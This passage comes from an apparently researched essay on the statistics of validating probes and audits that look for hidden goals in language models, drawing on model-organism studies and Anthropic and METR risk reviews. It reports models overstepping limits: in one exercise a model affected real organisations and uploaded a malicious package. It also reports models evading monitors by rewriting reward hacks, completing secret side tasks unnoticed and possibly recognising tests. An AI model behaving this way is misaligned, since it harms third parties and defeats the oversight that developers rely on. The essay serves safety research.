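The four invented models from earlier had accuracies of 90%, 82%, 70% and 58%, with a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 14 points. The interval for a fifth model is 75% ± 50 points, or 25% to 125%. The upper limit exceeds 100% because the formula assumes a bell curve, which has no upper bound. Calculating with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and gives 16% to 98%, so the team would know almost nothing about how well the recipe works on a fifth model.

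Cooney and colleagues' results for the Apollo probe are far more informative. The probe's balanced accuracy on prompted lies had a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.07 over 32 models, so the 95% interval for another model is about 0.70 to 0.98. One of the 32, Qwen3 4B, fell outside the interval with a score of 0.64, which is about as many as we should expect.

These intervals assume that the new model comes from the same population as the tested ones, that the models are independent, and that results follow a bell curve across models on whichever scale the team uses. They also assume enough prompts per model to keep chance errors small. Cooney and colleagues' 32 models aren't fully independent, since 23 came from three developers.

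Medical researchers use a similar formula to predict how well a diagnostic model will work in a new setting. The version in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* uses t with k − 2 degrees of freedom because the spread between studies is also estimated. This raises t from 3.18 to 4.30 with four studies, and with two it gives no interval. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls the change ad hoc and notes that the formula still assumes a bell curve. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* points out that with few studies, the data can do little to justify that assumption.

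The 95% is also an average over repeated sampling, as Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. A particular interval from four models may cover much less or more than 95% of the true effects.

### What a clean result does to a prior estimate

How much a developer can trust a clean result also depends on how likely misalignment was before the test. The inputs in the following example are illustrative.

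If 100 of 1,000 models like the one under audit have a hidden goal, the prior is 10%. With a specificity of 0.9, the detector clears 810 of the 900 benign models. With a sensitivity of 0.9, it also clears 10 of the 100 models with the goal. The chance that a cleared model has the goal is then 10/820, or 1.2%.

| Sensitivity | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result, prior 10% | Same, prior 30% |
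|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.74 | 3.1% | 11.0% |
| 0.55 | 5.3% | 17.6% |

The two lower sensitivities are the bounds for perfect scores on ten and five models. They are pessimistic, but a cautious developer can't rule them out. Under the 10% prior, a sensitivity of 0.55 falls just short of Cooney and colleagues' standard of 95% confidence that the model lacks the goal. Under the 30% prior, only a sensitivity of 0.90 meets it. Nobody has a well-founded prior for hidden goals in a new model, so testing the probe on more models can't settle the question by itself.

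The probe must also clear all of 29 benign models to support a lower bound of 0.9 on its specificity. If the team had tested only five misaligned and five benign models, and the probe had classified all ten correctly, the lower bounds on sensitivity and specificity would both be 0.55. A clean result would then lower the 10% prior only to 8.3%.

A positive result is harder to act on. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a 10% prior, half of the models the detector flags are benign.

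### Whether the audited model resembles the tested ones

These calculations treat the audited model as another draw from the population that supplied the test models. Statisticians call that population the reference class, and they call the models exchangeable if nothing known beforehand gives a reason to expect a different result from one than from another. The audited model usually differs from the test models in obvious ways: it is larger, it comes from a full commercial training process, and nobody deliberately gave it the trait.

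Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers can't yet say what a representative sample of language models would be. Models can differ in architecture, initial weights and training data, and researchers don't know which differences matter for a given finding. Existing models are also not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes.

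The headline success rate can depend heavily on the mix of test models. In AuditBench, the auditing agent found the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs with the best tool. That tool uses an auxiliary model to write varied openings for the target model to continue. The test models fall into four groups of equal size. Sheshadri and colleagues report success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% for the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% for the two trained on conversations. If nine in ten real cases resembled the models trained on conversations and the rest resembled those trained on documents, the success rate would be about 37%. Nobody knows the real proportion, and real cases may resemble neither kind.

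Biologists also have to justify studying one species to learn about others. *on model organisms 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that biologists find their model organisms in the wild. These animals share ancestors with the species they represent, and evolution shaped them all. The post distinguishes them from knockouts, animals in which scientists have disabled a gene. A language model fine-tuned to lie is more like a knockout mouse than a wild one in that researchers have altered it.

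### Damaged organisms and missing behaviours

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended trait. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* compares model organisms from three collections, including AuditBench, with the models they came from. Most still did well on a test of general knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably and had less consistent preferences.

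Some also repeated their training data. The documents used to train many AuditBench models describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4. Qwen3 14B organisms trained on such documents mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 completions, although no system prompt had mentioned either. Of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden behaviour as documented fact. An auditor could catch these models just by reading their output. A model that had developed a hidden goal by itself would have no such documents to repeat.

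In the comments, one of AuditBench's developers replied that the main results came from Llama. The Qwen versions had also learned a chat format without reasoning, which probably explains why some of them reasoned badly. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because a model trained to be poetic or flattering would be expected to follow instructions less well, but agreed that conspicuous quirks are a problem for model organisms meant to test auditors.

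Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose that an organism should show the behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce output and activations that resemble the base model's. They checked 80 published organisms that followed a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. Relative to the base model, these organisms scored 85.7% on chat quality and 46.7% on the naturalness of their reasoning.

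Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 organisms on the same rules with a gentler method, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Where this restored more of an organism's general ability, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, also tended to become more useful for recovering the rule. A tool can therefore look worse than it is when training has damaged the model it is tested on.

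The direction of the effect varies. Among medical organisms with a planted racial bias, a similar tool recovered more about the bias from those with better medical accuracy. Among organisms with a gender bias, those with better chat quality yielded less. A team therefore can't correct for damage by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the damage alone caused the differences.

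An organism may also fail to show the behaviour it is supposed to have. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench organisms made from Qwen3 14B, using criteria they had registered in advance:

- The organism shows the behaviour in more than 50% of its responses to prompts that should trigger it.
- The rate exceeds that of ordinary Qwen3 14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

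Only seven of the 13 organisms passed, including the one that invents citations and the one that defends the dignity of objects. The six that failed included those for secret loyalty to Russia, constant flattery and excessive deference to users. Failing does not prove that the behaviour is absent, since an organism could also fail if ordinary Qwen3 14B behaves in much the same way. The result doesn't carry over to the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues.

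Screening changes what a detector's score means. If six of the 13 organisms lacked their intended behaviour, a perfect detector would flag seven, and a team that counted all 13 as misaligned would report a sensitivity of 54%. But a team that keeps only the organisms with obvious behaviour learns nothing about how well the detector works on subtle cases.

Kane and colleagues' detection method fine-tunes a small share of an adapter's weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster. The method distinguished all seven organisms from ordinary Qwen3 14B, which gives a lower bound on sensitivity of 0.65 if the seven count as independent. The bound applies only to organisms that pass the screening. All seven comparisons used the same benign model, so they provide very little evidence about how often the method wrongly flags a benign model.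 Kane and colleagues say they did not establish either error rate.

### Behaviours that nobody planted for a test

Testing on models that already conceal things avoids some of these problems. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied openly downloadable Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3 32B often answered falsely and used 90 of them for the main test.

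The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had learned at least some of the facts. Fine-tuning the smaller of two Qwen models on general examples of honesty that didn't mention the censored subjects provided further evidence. Across ten answers to each question, the model gave 73% of the relevant facts after fine-tuning, compared with 26% before.

Casademunt and colleagues also trained probes on both models, using a method close to the Apollo probe's. On the smaller model, the probe detected false answers about as well as asking the model to check its own response, but on Qwen3 32B the probe did worse. The test probably overstated the probes' performance somewhat, because the researchers chose the prompt wording and layer partly using similar questions and left out responses that were hard to label.

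This supports claims about responses because each answer has its own label, but it covers only two models from one developer. The researchers also tried to get honest answers from three larger models, which brings the total to five censored models from three developers. If a censorship detector flagged all five, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be 0.55 if the models were independent, but only 0.37 if each developer counted once.

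Kane and colleagues also tested two natural behaviours. Gemma 3 27B expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and a Qwen3.6 model sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the adapter's weights on examples of these false claims produced 64% of the effect of training all the weights. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in Qwen, training 5% of the weights produced none of the effect.

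Natural cases are not a random sample either. Researchers can use only the behaviours that someone has discovered, which are probably easier to detect than the ones nobody has found. The developers also chose censorship deliberately, while a hidden goal could arise without anyone intending it.

### Grounds for extrapolating to another model

If no representative sample exists, researchers need other reasons to expect a result to carry over to other models. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another. The last column of the table shows how they apply to probes.

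| Correspondence | What is the same in both models | Example of a probe that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the mechanism does | A recipe rerun on the new model, with the layer chosen afresh |
| Positional | Its place, such as halfway through the layers | A recipe with a fixed layer |
| Developmental | The stage of training at which it appears | A recipe tested only on early checkpoints |
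| Relational | Its connections to other parts of the model | A probe meant to detect the cause of a lie |
| Configurational | Its geometry in the weights or activations | A frozen probe |

Trott tested two of these on Pythia, a family of small language models that researchers trained several times from different random starting points. The test covered nine versions of each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott looked for attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that focus on the token just before the current one.

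These heads emerged at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' locations were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, although the versions differed only in their random starting point.

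This favours recipes that search for the best layer in each new model over those that always use the same one. But the search requires labelled examples from the new model, which an auditor looking for a hidden goal would not have.

The Pythia results are a weaker basis for extrapolating to deception. Attending to the previous token helps any language model predict the next one, which would explain why they all learn to do it. Trott suggests that mechanisms closely tied to the training task are the most likely to generalise. Nothing similar guarantees that different models will represent a lie or a hidden goal in the same way. Trott also deliberately chose an easy case, with simple components and models that shared their training data.

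### Hard cases instead of a random sample

A team can also build test models that are likely to be harder to catch than the audited model. If a detector catches them all, it should catch easier cases too, and the team no longer needs a representative sample. Arcadia Alignment distinguishes severe model organisms, which give conservative estimates of how well a safety technique works, from natural ones, which are better for learning how a trait arises.

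Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe what makes a model that withholds answers from a weaker overseer a hard test for elicitation techniques. The model should withhold only what the overseer would be unlikely to discover, keep withholding under pressure, and still know the answers. Researchers learn little about a technique if it succeeds on a model that gives in after a few prompts or fails on one that has lost the knowledge.

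Finke and colleagues rebuilt earlier designs, most of which revealed many of their answers under persistent questioning or after brief retraining on unrelated text. They trained a new organism to resist both. It withheld its answers under every kind of prompting they tried and after most brief retraining, but revealed them after longer retraining.

A model that resists questioning isn't necessarily hard for a probe to catch, and Finke and colleagues say that methods that read a model's internals might still succeed. Szablewski and colleagues trained new models on the output of their organisms and tested them with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. The oracle identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on the new models, compared with 41.1% on the originals. However, the ranking of the original training methods by difficulty differed between tools.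 A team therefore has to make its hard cases hard for the particular detector it wants to test.

The formula 0.05^(1/n) does not apply to such models, because they are not a sample from any population. One miss refutes the claim that the detector catches every model of that kind, but the share of misses isn't an error rate for ordinary models. Successes are convincing only if the team could hide a trait at least as well as real training might, and Cooney and colleagues doubt that teams much smaller than a leading developer could do this.

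For a release decision, hard cases are probably the more relevant test, since the worst outcome would be to clear a model that is good at hiding. But they can't provide the sensitivity and specificity needed to calculate from a prior. A team that can build 60 organisms might make 29 benign ones, 21 varied misaligned ones and ten designed to defeat its detector. If all were independent and the detector made no mistakes, the lower bounds would be 0.90 for specificity and 0.87 for sensitivity on models like the 21. The team should report the ten hard cases separately and describe how it tried to hide the trait in them.

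## Can one model be validated on its own?

Building dozens of test models is expensive, and none of them is the model the company wants to release. The company could instead study that one model in depth. Some branches of psychology have long worked with very few subjects, and a model is a much more convenient subject than a person.

### Small-N and single-case designs

*Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends small-N designs in psychology, in which researchers take many measurements from a few people and analyse each person separately. Each person is a complete experiment, so each additional person is a replication. Smith and Little argue that recruiting more participants does not improve weak measurement, weak theories or poor control over error. In their simulations of a response-time study, the small-N design had more statistical power than the large-N design and gave clearer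 conclusions.

*Replications in Comparative Cognition* gives the example of the forgetting curve, which Hermann Ebbinghaus plotted in the 1880s by testing only his own memory. For the more recent *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks*, researchers collected 5,940 trials from each of the five or six people in an experiment to trace how performance changed with the time people had to process what they saw.

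In *Less Is More*, Normand (2016) recommends single-case designs, which study individuals intensively, and says psychology's reliance on comparing groups is arguably its most fundamental problem. In a common version, researchers switch a treatment on and off. Suppose a teacher draws lots to choose five of ten weeks in which a pupil will earn rewards for not interrupting. If those turn out to be the five quietest weeks, the reward probably worked, because only one of the 252 ways to choose five weeks from ten gives that match. One pupil is enough here, since the claim is only about that pupil.

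To support a claim about other pupils, a study would have to test them too. Even if all five people tested show an effect, the lower bound on the share of people who have it is only 0.55. Smith and Little consider such population estimates a secondary concern. That is reasonable for research on vision, because people's eyes work in much the same way. It is less reasonable for traits that only some individuals have, and a hidden goal may be one of them.

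### What researchers can do to a model

Researchers can copy a model and plant known traits in the copies, as Shenoy and colleagues did to train introspection adapters. They can throw away each copy after use, so one treatment doesn't affect the next. If they have kept earlier checkpoints, they can look for when in training a trait appeared. They can also edit activations while the model runs to test whether a signal affects behaviour or merely accompanies it.

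Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes such an edit to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a small group of customers. Researchers suppressed internal vectors related to recognising a test, then repeated a range of behavioural tests. The model became modestly more likely to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

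The first result is evidence about cause and effect in this model, and getting it requires no other models. The second is harder to interpret, because the model may have had no hidden tendency to deceive, or the edit may have left it aware enough of the test to keep one hidden. Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose misalignment that appears only when a situation seems real. Researchers could get such evidence by planting that kind of misalignment in a copy of the model and checking whether the edit reveals it.

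### A protocol for testing within one model

Suppose a company wants to use a probe to find out whether its model, the target, has a hidden goal. It could proceed as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Fix the probing recipe, the prompts and the summary statistic in advance. Here the statistic is the share of a model's responses that the probe flags.
2. Choose 20 hidden goals and plant each in two copies of the target, using a different training method for each copy. Check that the copies behave as intended.
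3. Make 30 benign copies with harmless changes, such as a new tone or a preference for short sentences. Use the same training methods and the same amount of training, so the probe can't succeed by detecting that a copy has been fine-tuned.
4. Train the probe on the copies with eight of the goals and on 11 benign copies. Both copies with a given goal must be on the same side of this split, or the probe could pass by recognising a goal it has already seen.
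5. Run the probe on the other 19 benign copies and set the threshold for accusing a model at the highest share flagged.
6. Test the probe on the 12 held-out goals.
7. Run the same prompts through the target and compare its result with the threshold.

If a new benign copy is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold, so the average false positive rate is 5%. If the probe catches both copies for all 12 held-out goals, the lower bound on its sensitivity to goals of this kind is 0.78. The team could add a causal test by removing the probe's direction from the planted copies' activations. If the direction matters to the goal, this should weaken the planted behaviour more than removing a random direction does.

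Every copy has the target's size, architecture and training history, so the team doesn't have to argue that a small public model resembles a large commercial one, which is a major weakness of most probe studies. The results support claims about how goals planted in this model affect the probe's scores. They could also help the company detect tampering, such as an employee secretly training a similar goal into the model after the tests.

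Copies made from the target don't show that the target has no goal of its own, because the benign copies would inherit any goal it already had.

| Share of responses flagged | If the target has no hidden goal | If the target has one |
|---|---|---|
| Benign copies | 1–3% | 5–7% |
| Threshold | 3% | 7% |
| Copies with a planted goal | 6–9% | 10–13% |
| Target | 2% | 6% |
| Verdict | Cleared | Cleared |

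The probe detects every planted goal in both columns, and the target passes in both. An auditor sees only one column and can't tell from it whether 6% is normal. That would take results from unrelated models known to be benign, and the auditor would again have to find enough comparable models.

An earlier checkpoint could serve as the reference instead, if the team is confident that the goal arose later. But Shire and Kim found that ordinary training can also change a probe's scores.

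If the goal is active only in some situations, the target's responses in other situations can serve as the comparison, because the probe's scores should be higher when the goal is active. Anthropic calls this context-dependent misalignment and contrasts it with coherent misalignment, which influences most of what a model does. Coherent misalignment would be harder to detect with a probe calibrated within one model, because few responses would be free of it. Anthropic considers behavioural audits better evidence about coherent misalignment than about context-dependent misalignment, because more situations would provoke the coherent kind and an audit is more likely to include one of them.

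### The missing positive case

The protocol lacks a confirmed example of a hidden goal that the target developed by itself. Such examples do exist for visible misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

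Nobody planted this behaviour, and it occurred in the model a developer would want to assess, so researchers could test a probe for unauthorised actions on these runs. If the probe flagged all nine, the lower bound on its sensitivity on such runs would be 0.72. But investigators could identify these runs from what the model did, whereas a probe for hidden goals has to work when the behaviour looks normal.

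Even a real incident may not show whether a model lied, which is the label needed to test a deception probe. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly said in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found that the environment contained clear evidence that it was not, and that the model's actions were consistent with its knowing this. But the model may have believed what it wrote, so a probe that flagged those statements as lies could be right or wrong.

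Researchers then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. So the behaviour doesn't seem to have required a firm belief that the situation was simulated, but this doesn't settle what the model believed the first time.

Planting a goal may also produce the wrong kind of positive case. Developers usually plant a behaviour by training the model briefly on narrow data. A natural goal might develop over a whole training run and become connected to much of what the model knows, so its activations could look different. Anthropic met a related problem when it tested whether Mythos Preview could keep secrets. The secrets were in the prompt, which may have made the model more likely to mention them than if it had learned them in training.

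Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered several proposed ways around the labelling problem and found them valuable but probably insufficient on their own. A within-model protocol combines some of them, but none of its steps makes the target a model with a known answer.

### Using a probe without understanding the model

Part of a probe's appeal is that developers can use it without knowing how the model produces a lie. One objection is that they may still need that knowledge to validate the probe. If researchers knew the mechanism behind a lie, they could check directly whether it was at work. Otherwise, they have to rule out other explanations for the probe's scores, which may itself require knowing the mechanism.

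Labelling lies and checking model organisms are both difficult for this reason. If researchers get the lies by instructing the model to deceive, the probe may respond to the instruction. If they compare several model organisms, they have to correct for differences in the length, style or language of the answers. The threshold also depends on which benign models they include, because different methods of harmless fine-tuning may shift the scores by different amounts.

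The objection is much weaker against probes that detect jailbreaks or requests for help with cyberattacks, because a person can label those from the text.

A pragmatic reply is that mechanistic explanations need validation too. Researchers often name an internal feature after the texts that activate it most, and their explanations of behaviour leave out a lot. To convince a company that its model is misaligned, they would still have to show the model misbehaving. An operator who wants to block the riskiest actions doesn't need a full explanation. If a probe stops 60 of 100 harmful actions with a tolerable number of false alarms, it is useful regardless of which internal property it detects.

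The same reasoning can justify running a hidden-goal probe that researchers have validated only on model organisms. The probe may miss a real case, but running it probably reduces the risk a little. This is enough for Cooney and colleagues' weak hope but not for their strong one, which requires knowing how often the probe would miss a hidden goal.

### Risk reports on named models

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk from its own misaligned models. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the models in use in summer 2025 and rated the risk of their contributing substantially to a catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. For its review of the report, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained further unpublished evidence from Anthropic in writing and in conversation.

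METR (2026) reviewed the report on the later Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the audit's sensitivity. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the audit had missed. METR's confidence in this one model also came partly from evidence outside the audit, since it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

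The *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview again rates the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. It describes the controls on its evidence in some detail.

| Evidence | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training for reward hacks, which earn reward without properly doing the task | Known reward hacks | About 90% detected often enough to count as severe |
| The same monitoring | Detectable hacks that Mythos Preview rewrote up to 50 times, with feedback from the monitor | About 40% fell below the severity threshold |
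| Alignment audit | Four exercises with deliberately misaligned models | The audit missed the latest model |
| Tests of doing a secret task unnoticed | Improved prompts, and a version trained to comply with harmful requests | No significant rise in success |

The first two controls test a monitor on individual transcripts, so they support response-level claims. The third is closer to the within-model protocol because it plants a known trait in a whole model. In the latest exercise, the model introduced bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Its developers hadn't trained it to conceal this, but they had chosen a behaviour that was hard to find.

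Anthropic says the miss fits its view that an audit can overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. The company also points out that its staff didn't use Mythos Preview in a way that would trigger this behaviour. That limits the immediate danger, but a new tool or a different way of managing memory could remove the protection.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from other models. Anthropic had seen no warning signs of dangerous hidden goals in earlier models, which it takes as some evidence about Mythos Preview. It gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases. Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and small changes to its normal training hadn't readily produced subtle or coherent misalignment. Those experiments used Claude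 Sonnet 4 models, which are much less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the results carry over.

Internal evidence has a smaller role. Anthropic draws some reassurance from what it calls a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of published findings, reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active while a model was misbehaving. This helps explain episodes that investigators already knew about, but it doesn't provide an error rate for finding a hidden goal in a model that has behaved well.

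The assessment of Mythos Preview lacks a positive case, so it relies partly on the argument that if the model had a coherent hidden goal, it would probably give itself away. In a test called SHADE-Arena, the model carries out a secret side task while a monitor watches. When Mythos Preview reasoned at length, it avoided detection about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. It also did not reliably keep a password secret over long conversations. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that the model underperformed on purpose in these tests but can't rule it out.

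### METR's judgement of the August report

Anthropic's next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, mainly covers Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. It concludes that severe misalignment affecting most of their behaviour is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, based on four arguments. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with adversarial training and a review of the actual training process each make it "somewhat unlikely".

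Four moderately strong arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail independently. Suppose that 10% of comparable models have a hidden goal, that each of four checks misses a third of those models, and that benign models always pass. If the misses are independent, a model that passes all four checks has only a 0.14% chance of having a hidden goal. If 5% of the models with a hidden goal can hide it from every check, and the other models' misses remain independent, that chance rises to about 0.7%, five times as high. Making the four checks better at catching those other models could not bring it below about 0.55%.

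The first limitation Anthropic lists is this kind of shared weakness: models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes. Anthropic also says that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than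 the published evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't test the models for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but the review appeared without redactions and with its conclusions unchanged.

METR can estimate that the risk is low and still distrust the methods, because a model with a hidden goal but too little ability to act on it could receive the same verdict as an aligned one. The verdict therefore doesn't validate any method for detecting such a goal, and it may not hold for a more capable successor, even if a probe's scores stay the same. More broadly, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard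 to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) had already questioned whether assessments should focus on one model at its public release. After a project that examined risk across a whole company, it judged regular assessments of companies much more promising. These could include models that only staff use and monitoring that covers several models, but they would still need a way to measure how often each detector misses.
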